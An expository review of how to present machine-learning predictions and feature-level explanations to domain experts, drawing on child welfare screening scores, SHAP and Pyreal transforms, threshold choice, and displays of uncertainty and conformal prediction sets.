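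Developers need features to be predictive, model-compatible and model-ready. Decision-makers usually care more that features are readable, human-worded and understandable. Other properties can matter to both groups. These needs often conflict. Standardising horsepower, for example, can make a model more accurate, but few people can interpret a horsepower of −0.6.

The missing birth date shows why a single label such as "interpretable" is too crude. That feature is readable, understandable and presumably predictive, but it is not meaningful to a screener. Experts can also be sure that a feature matters when it has no predictive power. Rewriting a feature's description can make it readable, but users will find it meaningful only if they learn why it is connected to the outcome. Otherwise, the developers would have to choose different features.

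### When experts prefer the raw data

The other four projects behind the taxonomy had different users, whose needs for features varied a great deal. In online education, instructors got the most from abstract concepts such as "participation", which combined hours of video watched with homework attempts. But they also needed to know how such a number was calculated. A feature named "test grade over time" could be the slope of a student's grades or the difference between the latest grade and the average, and an instructor might respond differently to each.

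Security analysts preferred the raw data to the model's features. They were looking for machines infected with malware that finds its controller by generating a long list of internet domain names. The attacker generates the same list and registers one of the names, and the malware tries the names until it connects. The model flagged suspicious machines using features such as the number of failed requests and how random the requested names looked. But the analysts had to investigate the names themselves to decide whether an attack was real, so they found the relevant lines of the log more useful. The designers found it hard to pick out those lines.

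Similarly, six clinicians with an average of 17.5 years of experience worked with models that predicted complications after heart surgery. They found summary features, such as a patient's average pulse, harder to interpret than the signals from which the software had calculated them. The resulting tool therefore displayed the original signals along with the contributions. In a satellite-monitoring project, however, showing the signal caused a problem because the software had filled gaps in the sensor data with estimates (imputation). Users could not tell the estimates from real readings and asked for them to be marked.

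The analysts and clinicians probably preferred the raw data because they already worked with logs and vital signs every day. For a screening team, the raw data would be years of case records, which the team would have only minutes to read. These are the researchers' accounts of their own projects, and none of the comparisons measured whether experts made better decisions with the raw data.

Raw data can also mislead experts about what a model used. If a model receives only a patient's average pulse, a dangerous spike has almost no effect on the predicted risk, but a clinician who sees the spike may assume that it raised the prediction. A display that shows the raw signal next to the feature should therefore make clear which of the two went into the model.

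### Transforms that make features easier to read

Developers routinely convert raw data into a form a model can use. Zytek and colleagues argue that explanations often need the reverse conversions, which common software libraries do not provide. They illustrate these conversions with public data on 30-by-30-metre patches of Roosevelt National Forest. The table applies most of the conversions to one patch.

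| Transform | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Undoing scaling | Elevation: 0.784 | Elevation: 3,179 m |
| Semantic binning | Elevation: medium (2,525–3,192 m) | Elevation zone: subalpine |
| Merging yes/no columns | Four columns, one per wilderness area, with only Comanche Peak true | Wilderness area: Comanche Peak |
| Aggregating numbers | Water 450 m away horizontally and 56 m vertically | Water 453 m away |
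| Using broader categories | A specific soil type | Geologic zone: igneous and metamorphic |
| Combining into a concept | Three measures of shade, at 9 am, noon and 3 pm | Light level: high |
| Flagging imputed values | Elevation, with no indication of its source | Elevation, with a flag if the value is an estimate |

Semantic binning groups numbers by distinctions that matter in the field. Developers often divide a range into equal widths instead, which can help a model but produces groups like "2,525 to 3,192 metres" that mean nothing to an ecologist. In child welfare, the screeners often relied on age groups that follow a child's development, such as infant, toddler and teenager. The researchers also suggest aggregating features, for example by adding up referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse into one count, and linking a feature to raw data, as in the heart-surgery tool.

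Each of these changes is simple for the feature's value. The harder question is what should happen to its contribution.

### Merging four age features into one

Suppose a model stores a child's age in four columns, and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features, produces the following contributions for an infant.

| Column | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Age in years | 0 | −1 |
| Under one | True | +5 |
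| One to three | False | +1 |
| Older than three | False | 0 |
| **Merged: age** | **Infant** | **+5** |

The merged line is the sum, −1 + 5 + 1 + 0 = +5, so the screener reads "Age: infant, +5". Without the merge, she would see age listed as both a protective factor and a risk factor. An age category that doesn't apply to the child can still have a contribution because SHAP compares the child with the average. If "one to three" has a weight of −5 and a fifth of the children in the data are that age, its contribution for an infant is −5 × (0 − 0.2) = +1.

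For a weighted sum like the Colorado model, this addition is exact. Each column changes the prediction by the same amount whatever the other columns contain, so it makes no difference whether SHAP introduces the age columns separately or all at once. (This assumes that SHAP fills in an unknown column without using the known ones to guess its value.)

Summing the SHAP values of related columns can give the wrong total when features interact. Suppose a rule-based model adds 6 points only if age in years, "under one" and the number of past referrals all match this child's values. All three columns are needed, so SHAP gives each 2 points. Adding up the two age columns gives age 4 points and leaves 2 for referrals. But if SHAP treats age as a single feature from the start, age and referrals get 3 points each.

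| Method | Age | Past referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate separately, then add | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 |
| Treat age as one feature | 3 | 3 |

Both versions account for all 6 points, but the summed version depends on how the developers stored age. If age were stored in five columns that all had to match, it would get 5 of the 6 points, even though the child and the prediction were the same. The two versions differ only when an interaction involves at least two columns from the group and at least one column outside it.

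Screeners think of age as one thing, so the second method seems better for them when the two give different results. The developers can apply it by running SHAP on the original features and treating the conversion into columns as part of the model. Zytek notes that one version of SHAP allows this, but it can be slow because it cannot use the model's internal structure. Many people simply add the columns' SHAP values instead. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) do this for the columns that record race in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, using a model built from decision trees, where features can interact.

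### Grouping ages before or after the explanation

Binning a feature before calculating its contribution can change an explanation much more than merging does. A designer can calculate the contribution of a child's exact age and then display the age as "infant" without changing the contribution. But if the software replaces the exact age with the age group before running SHAP, the model receives a different input, and SHAP explains the model's output for that input.

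Hwang and colleagues tested this by keeping an income model fixed and changing only how they represented age. For one person, age was the most important feature when they used the exact value, but fell to fifth when they replaced it with the median of one of 12 equally wide age groups. The prediction did not change. Across all their experiments, some of which retrained the model, age moved by as many as 20 places.

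Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, ran a similar test with better controls. SHAP often estimates contributions from random samples, so its results vary slightly between runs. Patel first measured this variation, then sorted ages into three, five or ten groups and explained the same 120 predictions from a fixed model. In all six versions, the contribution of age changed by more than the variation between runs, and the median change was 2.4 to 59 times as large as that variation. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8 per cent of people. LIME, a rival method that fits a simple model around each case, was no safer, because its estimates varied between runs 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's.

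The reason is easy to see in the coarsest version, which replaced every age under 41.3 with 29.2. Patel shows that, for this form of SHAP, explaining the model with grouped ages is mathematically identical to explaining the original model for a person aged 29.2. So a 40-year-old gets an explanation meant for someone more than ten years younger.

The two studies disagree about how much rankings change. Patel found that the order of the features hardly changed, and the typical person kept the same top three. Hwang and colleagues emphasise the largest drops they found, and they split categories into many columns, which lets a feature fall further in the ranking. The damage may therefore be small for a screener who only looks at which factors come first. The lengths of the bars are less reliable. Designers can avoid the problem by computing the explanation before grouping.

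### How Pyreal rewrites an explanation

Doing these conversions by hand takes a lot of code. *Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes software that automates them. In one example, an estate agent wants to know why a model predicts a certain median price for a block of houses. The usual explanation lists latitude and longitude separately and gives the block's median income as 1.23. Pyreal's explanation gives the neighbourhood, San Bruno, and an income of $34,231.

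Ordinary software uses converters called transformers to change data from one form to another. Pyreal adds two functions to them, one that applies the same change to a finished explanation and one that undoes it. Developers mark each transformer by whether the model needs it and whether it makes features easier for the intended users to read. The software then works in five steps.

1. It converts the original data into the form that the explanation method needs.
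2. It runs the explanation method, converting the data further whenever the model has to make a prediction.
3. It undoes, in the explanation, the changes that made features harder to read. For example, it adds up the contributions of yes/no columns.
4. It applies any changes that only improve readability, such as turning coordinates into the name of a neighbourhood.
5. It converts the values for the case in the same way, so that each contribution appears next to the value it belongs to.

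In symbols, if $E_A$ is the explanation that comes out of the second step, the one that users see is

$$E_I = h\bigl(h'(E_A)\bigr)$$

where $h'$ undoes the unhelpful changes and $h$ applies the helpful ones. The rule for each change depends on the type of explanation. Undoing standardisation leaves a SHAP contribution as it was and only changes the value beside it. Some changes cannot be undone, for instance when a feature combines several others and there is no way to divide up its contribution. Pyreal then stops and shows the values in the last form it could reach, so that they still match the contributions.

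Pyreal's third step adds up contributions, so it has the same limitation as the age example. If the model includes interactions between features, the sum may differ from the SHAP value computed for the group as a whole.

### Did people find the rewritten explanations more useful?

The researchers recruited 94 people online and showed each ten charts of SHAP contributions, five from a model of house prices and five from a model of students' exam results. Each person saw one set in Pyreal's wording and the other in the model's own terms, and rated every chart from 1 ("not at all useful") to 5 ("extremely useful").

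| Participants | Number | Average with Pyreal | Average without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little data experience, no real-estate experience | 28 | 3.06 | 2.40 |
| More data experience, no real-estate experience | 36 | 2.73 | 3.01 |
| Real-estate experience (house-price charts only) | 30 | 2.88 | 2.72 |

The people with little experience of data or real estate benefited most. Of the 23 people who explained what was wrong with a chart that used the model's terms, 21 had trouble with the features or their values, and one asked, "what does -0.58 bedrooms mean?" Nine people reported confusion about features in the Pyreal charts. Seven comments on the Pyreal charts criticised the model's reasoning, for example by saying that income had too much influence on the price, compared with one on the other charts. These criticisms are a better sign than the ratings, because people can only object to a model's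 reasoning if they can follow it.

The difference was only 0.16 points for people with real-estate experience, who are the closest match to domain experts. Some of them misread the data in either form because each row described a block of houses and they were used to thinking about single homes. One was puzzled by a total of 190 bedrooms. Clearer wording for each feature doesn't help if the expert misunderstands what the features describe.

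A second study showed 20 new participants both versions side by side. The 12 with little data experience chose Pyreal's version in 110 of 120 comparisons (92 per cent). The other eight chose it in 61 of 80 (76 per cent), although people with data experience had given it lower ratings in the first study. Perhaps people with data experience are comfortable with standardised numbers until they see the alternative. Both studies measured opinions about charts, and no participant had to make a decision with them.

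The strongest evidence for Pyreal comes from a test with programmers, which Zytek reports in her thesis. She asked ten experienced machine-learning developers to produce readable SHAP explanations for three datasets without Pyreal. Eight made mistakes that significantly changed the result, usually by converting data too often or not enough, and the work took 4.87 hours on average. Seventeen less experienced programmers did the same task with Pyreal in 24 minutes on average, and one made a mistake. The comparison overstates Pyreal's advantage because its users had sample code that needed only small changes. But most of the wrong explanations looked reasonable, so a screener or doctor could not have noticed the error.

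### When friendlier wording misleads

Rewording a feature can make an explanation less faithful to what the model did. Zytek and colleagues distinguish this faithfulness from accuracy, which is how well an explanation predicts what happens in new cases. They suggest that accurate explanations may be more useful to screeners than faithful ones, because the screeners wanted information about the child whose case they were screening, in their own language.

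The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The screeners asked for plain statements and for fewer, clearer age features, and both requests can be met without making the explanation less faithful to the model. "Child does not have siblings" means the same as "Child has siblings: False", and in a weighted sum, the contributions of separate age features can be added together exactly. The screeners never had to choose between an explanation that was true of the model and one that was true of the world.

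Other changes do involve such a choice. Suppose past referrals for physical abuse contribute +4 to a child's score and referrals for emotional abuse contribute −4. A single line for "past referrals" would show 0, and the screener would conclude that the family's history made no difference, even though the model relied on it heavily and in a way she might want to question. The sum is correct, but it hides the two contributions, which would have helped her judge the score.

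A broad concept can hide even more, including a model's use of race. The taxonomy paper gives the example of a model that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime and raises the predicted risk for Black people. A dishonest developer could include race in a feature named "socioeconomic factors", and the explanation would never mention race. Hwang and colleagues found that ordinary data preparation can also make race look unimportant. When they merged White and Black people, or White and Asian people, into one category, the contribution of race could fall almost to zero. Someone who sees only that small number cannot tell how the developers defined the categories.

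Familiar words can unintentionally mislead. To a social worker, a "protective factor" is something that keeps a child safe, such as a trusted adult. In the Colorado tool it was anything that lowered the score, including two missing birth dates. The screener who objected to this was right that the term didn't fit, even if the pattern the model found was real. The researchers did not test "lowers the score", which would have been more accurate but perhaps slower to read.

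A strange feature like this is worth showing because the missing birth dates had a large effect on the score. Without that line, the screener would see a low score and only sensible reasons for it, and would probably trust it more. The line gives her grounds for doubting the prediction in this case. Removing features that contribute almost nothing does little harm, and the final version of the tool shows a short list by default.

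If the developers agree that the pattern is an accident of record-keeping, they can remove the feature and retrain the model, so that the screen and the model match again. This may make the model less accurate, and Zytek and colleagues point out that restricting a model to features people find meaningful also prevents it from picking up unexpected patterns.

As a practical test, a change of wording is acceptable if someone could work back from the screen to the model's own features and contributions. Undoing a scale or rephrasing a negative passes easily. Merged and grouped features pass if the expert can open the line and see its parts, so a "socioeconomic factors" line that cannot be opened fails. The only good reason to accept such a line is privacy, since some users may not be entitled to see readable details about a family.

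### Choosing the inputs is a policy decision

Designers decide which features a model should use before they decide how to word them. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* examines such decisions in the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, a form that caseworkers fill in when they investigate a family. More than 30 US states adopted the form, and developers have since used its items in prediction models. In a regression on about 2,000 cases, the item for the parents' "cooperation with agency" was one of the strongest predictors of the overall risk to the child. Each one-point increase in the rating for poor cooperation multiplied the odds of a higher-risk classification by about 1.5.

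"Low cooperation with agency" is a caseworker's opinion of how the parents responded to the agency's intervention, but it reads like a fact about the parents. It doesn't measure whether the intervention made the child safer. It also correlated strongly with the same caseworker's ratings of parenting skills and nurturance, and a caseworker who gets on badly with a family may give low marks for all three. Caseworkers gave the overall risk rating too, so the regression may partly show that their impressions are consistent. Wording such as "caseworker rated the parents as uncooperative, March 2024" would at least tell a screener whose judgement it was.

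The ratings also differed from what caseworkers wrote in their notes. When caseworkers described an unsafe home in the notes, they recorded no risk on the form in 31.5 per cent of cases. When they indicated in the notes that a child could protect themselves, they recorded at least a moderate risk on that item in 45.4 per cent. These are not error rates, because the same caseworker wrote both, and the notes sometimes took account of later events, such as a parent acting to protect the child. But a model that uses only the form lacks that context, and no explanation of the model can supply it.

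Race is the hardest feature to decide on. In the United States, it may be illegal to base a decision about a person on race, which is a strong reason to leave it out of a model. But other features can stand in for race, and a list of contributions would not show that they do. If race is included, the list can reveal its direct effect, but the model may treat similar families differently because of it. The decision belongs to the agency and the public it answers to, since a designer cannot settle it by choosing a display. Either way, screeners should know that a score can be unfair even when race is not on the list.

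The Colorado model uses the family's history but leaves out the current allegation. This has a clearer advantage, because a team could otherwise count the allegation twice, once when reading the call and again when looking at the score. But it also means a shocking report can get a low score, and a screener who doesn't know the allegation was left out may think the score means the report is not serious.

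Lists of contributions don't show such omissions well, because a feature that is not in the model has no line. Pyreal can even obscure them by assigning a contribution of 0 to available features that the model doesn't use. To a reader, these look the same as features that the model used but that happened to make no difference. Labeling them "not used" would be clearer.

The screeners noticed some gaps themselves, for example that an earlier, still open case might already have dealt with the problem. They knew the case well enough to spot this, but they had to work it out each time. A fixed sentence beside the score could save them some of that effort: "This score uses only past records, not today's report."

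## How should the prediction itself be shown?

Screeners see a score from 1 to 20, which stands for a probability that the model calculates. The developers could instead have shown the probability, a coloured band or a recommendation. The table lists the main ways to show a prediction, with invented examples.

| Form | Example | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | "14% chance of removal" | The size of the risk | Any hint about when to act |
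| Rank score | "15 out of 20" | The order of cases | The size of the risk |
| Coloured band | Yellow | A rough level | Differences within the band |
| Alert | "High risk", above a cut-off only | Which cases pass the cut-off | How far above or below it they are |
| Recommendation | "Screen in" | An action | The risk and the value judgement behind the action |
| Range or set | "Between 8% and 22%", or "disease B or D" | How uncertain the prediction is | A single answer |

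A designer can convert a probability into a score, then a band, then an alert, but no one can recover the probability from the alert. Showing the probability therefore gives experts the most information, but they often ignore or misread it, and some make better decisions with less detail.

### What a score of 15 means

To make a 20-point scale of this kind, developers rank a large group of children by predicted risk and cut the ranking into 20 bins, each holding 5 per cent of the children. A score of 15 means the child's predicted risk is higher than that of about 70 per cent of the group and lower than that of about 25 per cent.

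Removal is rare, so most of the bins cover a narrow range of low probabilities, while the top few cover a wide range. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports figures from a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, which a 2024 research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services identifies as Larimer County. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for Douglas County. The table restates both sets of figures as expected removals within two years among 100 children with the same score.

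| Score | Larimer County | Douglas County |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 5 |
| 15 | 14 | Not reported |
| 20 | 48 | 35 |

In Larimer County, removals rise by about 14 between scores of 1 and 15, or one per step, and by another 34 between 15 and 20, or almost seven per step. The risk at 20 is more than three times the risk at 15, though a screener might think of it as only a third higher.

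A score of "20 out of 20" also looks like near certainty, even though the authorities would be expected to leave at home 52 of every 100 children with that score in Larimer County and 65 of every 100 in Douglas County. A social worker who moved from one county to the other would have to relearn what the score meant.

The Larimer screen listed a score for each child in the household and showed the highest most prominently. This makes the child at greatest risk harder to overlook, but it also gives large families more chances of a high score. The second effect is probably small because siblings' scores are usually close. The screen also showed the probability in the bottom-left corner, and the workers knew that risk did not rise evenly with the score, but Grimon and Mills found that the workers seem to have discussed only the score.

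### How screening teams used the score in 207 referrals

Eiermann and colleagues studied what teams do with such a number. Douglas County randomly gave some screening teams access to the score and videotaped 52 meetings. The 41 usable recordings cover 207 real referrals, only some of which went to teams with access. Those teams opened the score after they had read the family's history and the new report, discussed the case and reached a view. The screen showed the score on a dial, next to a chart of the predicted placement rate (the share of children removed from home) at every point on the scale.

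When an extreme score matched their view, teams remarked that it "sounds about right" and moved on. The researchers never saw teams question a score they agreed with. Scores in the middle frustrated people. One team was unsure about a complex case and looked up the score, but it was an 8, which didn't help. One caseworker called such scores "useless", and another said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me. I don't know what that means."

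Nobody discussed the percentages on the chart. Eiermann and colleagues suggest this may be because the score was more prominent, or because the percentages in the middle of the scale were too similar to seem meaningful. A designer would need to know which explanation is right, because making the percentages larger could help only if they weren't prominent enough. If the middle percentages are similar, the caseworkers were largely correct that a middle score told them little.

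A 12 is in the middle of the ranked scale, where the typical referred child falls, and that child is unlikely to be removed. In Larimer County, a 12 would mean fewer than 14 removals in 100. A dial may add to the misunderstanding that a 12 is a toss-up, since a needle near the middle suggests that the evidence is evenly balanced.

The teams paid most attention to the score when it surprised them, and then mostly found reasons to discount it. In one meeting, a caseworker guessed that a score would be 8, learned that it was 15, asked about the family's history and said, "I'm gonna stick with 8." Caseworkers argued that the model relied too much on old records, gave too much weight to factors such as alcohol, or lacked information about the family's situation. One team screened out a child with a score of 19 because the problems were in the past and the agency had already investigated them.

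Some of these arguments were sound, since the model had no access to the new report. Others were mistaken because caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the Douglas County model did not use them. The screen did not show the reasons for the score, so the teams could not check their guesses.

Eiermann and colleagues also ran a logistic regression of the teams' decisions on the scores and found no significant link (β = −0.02, standard error 0.04, p = 0.72, where β is the change in the log odds of an investigation for each extra point). The standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.10 to 0.06. For a score ten points higher, the odds of an investigation could be anywhere from about 60 per cent lower to about 80 per cent higher. This range rules out a strong tendency to investigate high scores but not a modest one. The regression also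 cannot isolate the score's influence, which would require a comparison with teams that did not see it.

In two cases in the transcripts, a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided to screen out a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial information. After they saw a score of 16, a caseworker urged the others to take the uncertainty about the child's cuts seriously. In the other, the team had planned to screen out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After they saw a score of 20, they alerted the colleagues handling that referral and proposed a joint investigation.

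These findings come from one county and an early version of the tool, which the county has since updated. The caseworkers knew that researchers would study the recordings, and some admitted they had not read the training materials. A team that has already agreed on a decision also has a reason to defend it, so the display does not fully explain the teams' resistance. A score can still be useful when workers resist it. In Grimon and Mills's trial, access to the score reduced children's injury-related hospital admissions, although workers did not follow it mechanically.

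### Where to draw the line

A screening team has to turn a 20-point scale into a yes or no. Eiermann and colleagues note that the teams could have agreed on an acceptable level of risk and investigated every case above it, but they never saw a team do so. Choosing such a threshold means comparing two kinds of error. Suppose an agency considers it nine times as bad to miss a child in danger as to investigate a family needlessly. An investigation is then worthwhile when 9*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of danger, which puts the threshold at 10 per cent. In general,

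$$p^* = \frac{C_{\text{needless}}}{C_{\text{needless}} + C_{\text{missed}}}$$

where each *C* is the cost of that error. If removal stood in for danger, a score of 15 in Larimer County would be above the 10 per cent line. If the agency considered the two errors equally bad, the threshold would be 50 per cent, and not even a 20 would reach it in either county. The threshold is therefore a value judgement, and the agency has to make it. It can also be only a rough guide, because removal is not the same thing as danger.

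Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a model that gives scores from 1 to 20, but its display replaces some scores with labels. If the score is 18 or more and the household includes a child under 16, the screener sees "high-risk protocol" instead of the number. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the screener sees "low-risk protocol". In all other cases the screener sees the score. Each label also sets a default decision, to screen in for high risk or screen out for low risk, which supervisors can override.

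These labels spare screeners from interpreting many of the middle scores, but they hide the difference between an 18 and a 20. They also combine a prediction with a policy about age, and a screener who doesn't know the policy could mistake the label for a measure of risk alone. In interviews cited in the department's summary, some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. Still, in an early study that the department cites, supervisors overrode about a quarter of the mandatory decisions to screen in.

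### When less information leads to better decisions

A simple label can improve decisions if people would otherwise give a probability too little weight. Suppose a loan has a 55% chance of being repaid. A lender who thinks refusing a good loan is as bad as approving a bad one should approve it, but a cautious loan officer sees "55%" and refuses. If the screen shows only "above 50%", the officer cannot tell this loan from one with a 90% chance, and is more likely to approve both.

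Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, compared ways of showing a prediction to 150 loan specialists, who reviewed simplified versions of real applications and earned a bonus for each correct decision. Some received no AI help, some saw the probability of repayment, and others saw only whether it was above a threshold of 30, 50 or 70 per cent. Wrong approvals and wrong rejections affected the bonus equally, so theory favoured the 50 per cent threshold. Specialists with that threshold were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the probability and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. They also did better than the groups with the other two thresholds, so the choice of threshold mattered as well as the simplicity of the display.

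The experiment was unusually favourable to a simple signal. The specialists' own reading of an application added nothing to the AI's prediction, so anything that made them follow the AI more closely would have raised their accuracy. But a child welfare team has the caller's account, which the model lacks, and a simple signal could lead the team to give that account too little weight.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied people who did have something to add. Participants without special training judged whether statements were true or false. The researchers estimated *V*(*x*), the chance that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing an AI probability of *x* that it is true. They found that *V* curves upwards, which means that for any two probabilities

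$$V\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}\right) \le \frac{V(x_1)+V(x_2)}{2}$$

When a display merges two equally common kinds of case into one average probability, people's accuracy is no higher than their average accuracy when the display keeps the two kinds separate. The full probability should therefore be the best display.

In a second experiment, however, participants did about as well with a three-level "stoplight" version as with the full probability, and better with either than with no AI help. The stoplight version showed each level as a probability rather than a colour, so the result supports using few levels but does not show how people respond to red, yellow and green. Participants also gave too little weight to probabilities near 0 or 100 per cent, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement.

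Professionals can also give predictions too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), radiologists did no better on average with AI predictions than without them, partly for this reason. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, AI helped when the radiologist was unsure and the prediction was close to certain, while uncertain predictions made performance worse. Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-authored the radiology study, proposed showing AI assistance only when clinicians are unsure.

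A child welfare agency could similarly hide the middle scores that its teams find useless. But teams may still try to interpret a missing score. In Douglas County, referrals that arrived after 5 pm had no scores, and the teams speculated about what the scores would have been. If an agency hides some scores, the screen should at least show the reason.

A more troubling option is to show an altered probability. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) starts with a calibrated model, in which events given a 14 per cent probability happen 14 per cent of the time. The researchers adjusted the displayed probabilities using prospect theory, a psychological account of how people distort risks, and people's decisions improved. But the adjusted number is no longer the model's estimate. A screener who found out might reasonably stop trusting the display, and would have trouble justifying a decision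 based on it. Dreyfuss and Hoong's "above 50%" avoids this problem because it is true, though less detailed.

### Showing how uncertain a prediction is

A probability of 14 per cent reflects uncertainty about what will happen to a child, but not how uncertain the estimate is. The estimate might be based on thousands of similar families or only a few. Designers can show uncertainty about the estimate with a range, a chart or a warning.

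Early studies of showing uncertainty were encouraging. Rollwagen and colleagues cite an experiment on skin cancer screening in which people relied on a model more appropriately when its uncertainty appeared as a frequency, such as "8 out of 10". In another experiment, 17 people without special training thought more analytically about house prices when they saw how uncertain the predictions were. Recent studies of professionals have had less consistent results.

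Rollwagen and colleagues' own study tested forecasts of care demand and staff absences on a hospital ward, as well as the scheduling advice. The 16 ward managers and nurses saw the forecasts as a plain line and as a line inside a shaded 95 per cent prediction interval, the range that should contain the true value 95 per cent of the time. A third version added a comparison of past forecasts with what had happened. Participants then picked out particular days. The table gives their average F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed days and wrong ones.

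| Task | Plain line | With interval | With interval and past forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find days that need action | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Find the least certain absence forecasts | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Find the most certain demand forecasts | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |

Many participants looked for the highest or lowest point of the shaded band instead of its width, and a note explaining the band did not solve the problem. Their confidence in their decisions fell from 5.00 out of 7 with the plain line to 3.94 with the interval. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty??" Another suggested scheduling spare staff on days when the absence forecast was very uncertain.

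The intervals did not visibly harm performance on the main task, but that task was a weak test because the screen already highlighted the days that needed action, so participants could find them without understanding the forecast. The study also cannot show whether the loss of confidence was justified, because the researchers drew the intervals by hand to suit the tasks. They recommend replacing the intervals with something simpler, such as coloured risk categories or written warnings about very uncertain forecasts. A warning could also suggest an action, for example "absences hard to predict: consider one extra nurse".

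Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, measured decisions directly. Thirty pharmacists compared photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images, 100 times with AI help and 100 times without. For half of them, the AI help was only ticks and crosses for features such as colour and shape. The others also saw a histogram of 50 predictions for the same photograph. A narrow green peak meant the predictions agreed, and a flat, multicoloured spread meant they did not. The researchers added errors so that the advice was right only 79 per cent of the time.

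| Situation | No AI | Plain advice | Advice with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI correctly advises rejection | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Right drug, AI correctly advises acceptance | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI wrongly advises acceptance | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI wrongly advises rejection | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All decisions | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

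The percentages are the share of decisions that were correct. Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected pharmacists against bad advice to accept a wrong drug, but the evidence is very weak. Each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so 83.3 and 76.7 per cent are 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30. The two groups were also different people, and the histogram group was about seven years younger on average.

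The histogram's drawback is clearer. When the AI advised accepting correctly filled bottles, pharmacists rejected 5.9 per cent of them with the histogram, compared with 0.8 per cent with plain advice. According to the study, about 1.5 per cent of prescriptions contain a dispensing error. If the advice were always right and pharmacists behaved as they did in the experiment, the histogram would lead to about 50 extra needless rejections in every 1,000 prescriptions and catch about one more wrong drug in every 1,500 prescriptions. That trade-off might be worthwhile for a dangerous drug, but probably not for every bottle.

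In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) report eye-tracking data from the same pharmacists. Those who saw the histogram spent longer looking at the original photographs. This is a better response than that of the ward managers and nurses, who looked less at the shift plan when the advice came with reasons. The longer viewing is hard to reconcile with Lester and colleagues' finding that the histogram group usually decided faster, although the eye-tracking analysis left out some unusual measurements.

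An expert who knows why a prediction is uncertain may have a better idea of what to do about it. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, divide the uncertainty among the features. Their software tries to reconstruct a patient's data from the model's internal summary of it, on the assumption that it will do badly with patients unlike those in the training data. The uncertainty is

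$$\sigma = \sum_j \omega_j\,\lvert x_j - \hat{x}_j \rvert$$

where $x_j$ is the patient's value for feature *j*, $\hat{x}_j$ is the reconstructed value and $\omega_j$ is the feature's share of importance in the prediction. In one lung cancer case, the model wrongly predicted cancer with an uncertainty of 0.916, of which 0.48 came from the feature "smoker". An oncologist took this to mean that a yes or no was not enough and that doctors needed to know how much the man smoked. This is a useful question, but it came from the oncologist's knowledge. The method had found only that the model reconstructed this feature badly.

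In a user study with medical experts, showing which features caused the uncertainty, rather than the uncertainty score alone, raised the experts' confidence in correct predictions and lowered it in wrong ones. This suggests that an uncertainty score is more useful when the interface also shows the reason for it.

### Sets of possible answers

When there are several possible answers, a model can list all the plausible ones. Conformal prediction is a method for deciding how long the list should be. Developers take past cases that the model did not train on and measure how poorly each true answer fitted the model's prediction. They then find a cut-off that would have included the true answer in, say, 95 per cent of those cases, and apply it to new ones. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives the example of a patient whose list is {B, D}, meaning the disease is B or D. A higher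 confidence level makes the lists longer.

Such a set can suggest a next step. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), one breast cancer patient's set contained "indeterminate" and two subtypes that differ in their level of the protein HER2. A doctor can see from this that the patient needs another HER2 test before treatment. Across four tasks, the set contained the right answer in 79.7 per cent of the cases where the model's single best answer was wrong. That figure means little without the size of the sets, because a set that lists every possible answer always contains the right one. The study did not measure what doctors did with the sets.

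The 95 per cent guarantee is easy to misunderstand. It describes the method's average performance over many cases, not this particular patient's chance of having B or D. It also averages over the different samples of past cases that developers might have used to set the cut-off. If each hospital used only 19 past cases, about one in seven would get prediction sets that contain the right answer less than 90 per cent of the time. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the guarantee may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on too few cases.

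How people use these sets is less clear than how to calculate them. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) cautions against using any single experiment to decide which level of confidence suits decision-makers in general. The sets also seem better suited to diagnosis than to screening. A doctor who sees {B, D} can order a test that distinguishes the two diseases. A screening team has only two options, so an uncertain set would contain both, {screen in, screen out}, and would help the team no more than a score of 12 does.

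## Which charts and comparisons explain a prediction best?

The Colorado screeners liked the list of contributions best. It is a bar chart with one bar for each factor. Its designer has to choose the direction, order, colours and labels of the bars, and what to compare each value with. These choices can change how people read the chart even when the numbers stay the same. Designers can also use what-if tables, similar past cases or simple rules, and several recent studies have asked professionals to compare such displays.

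### Colour, labels and order

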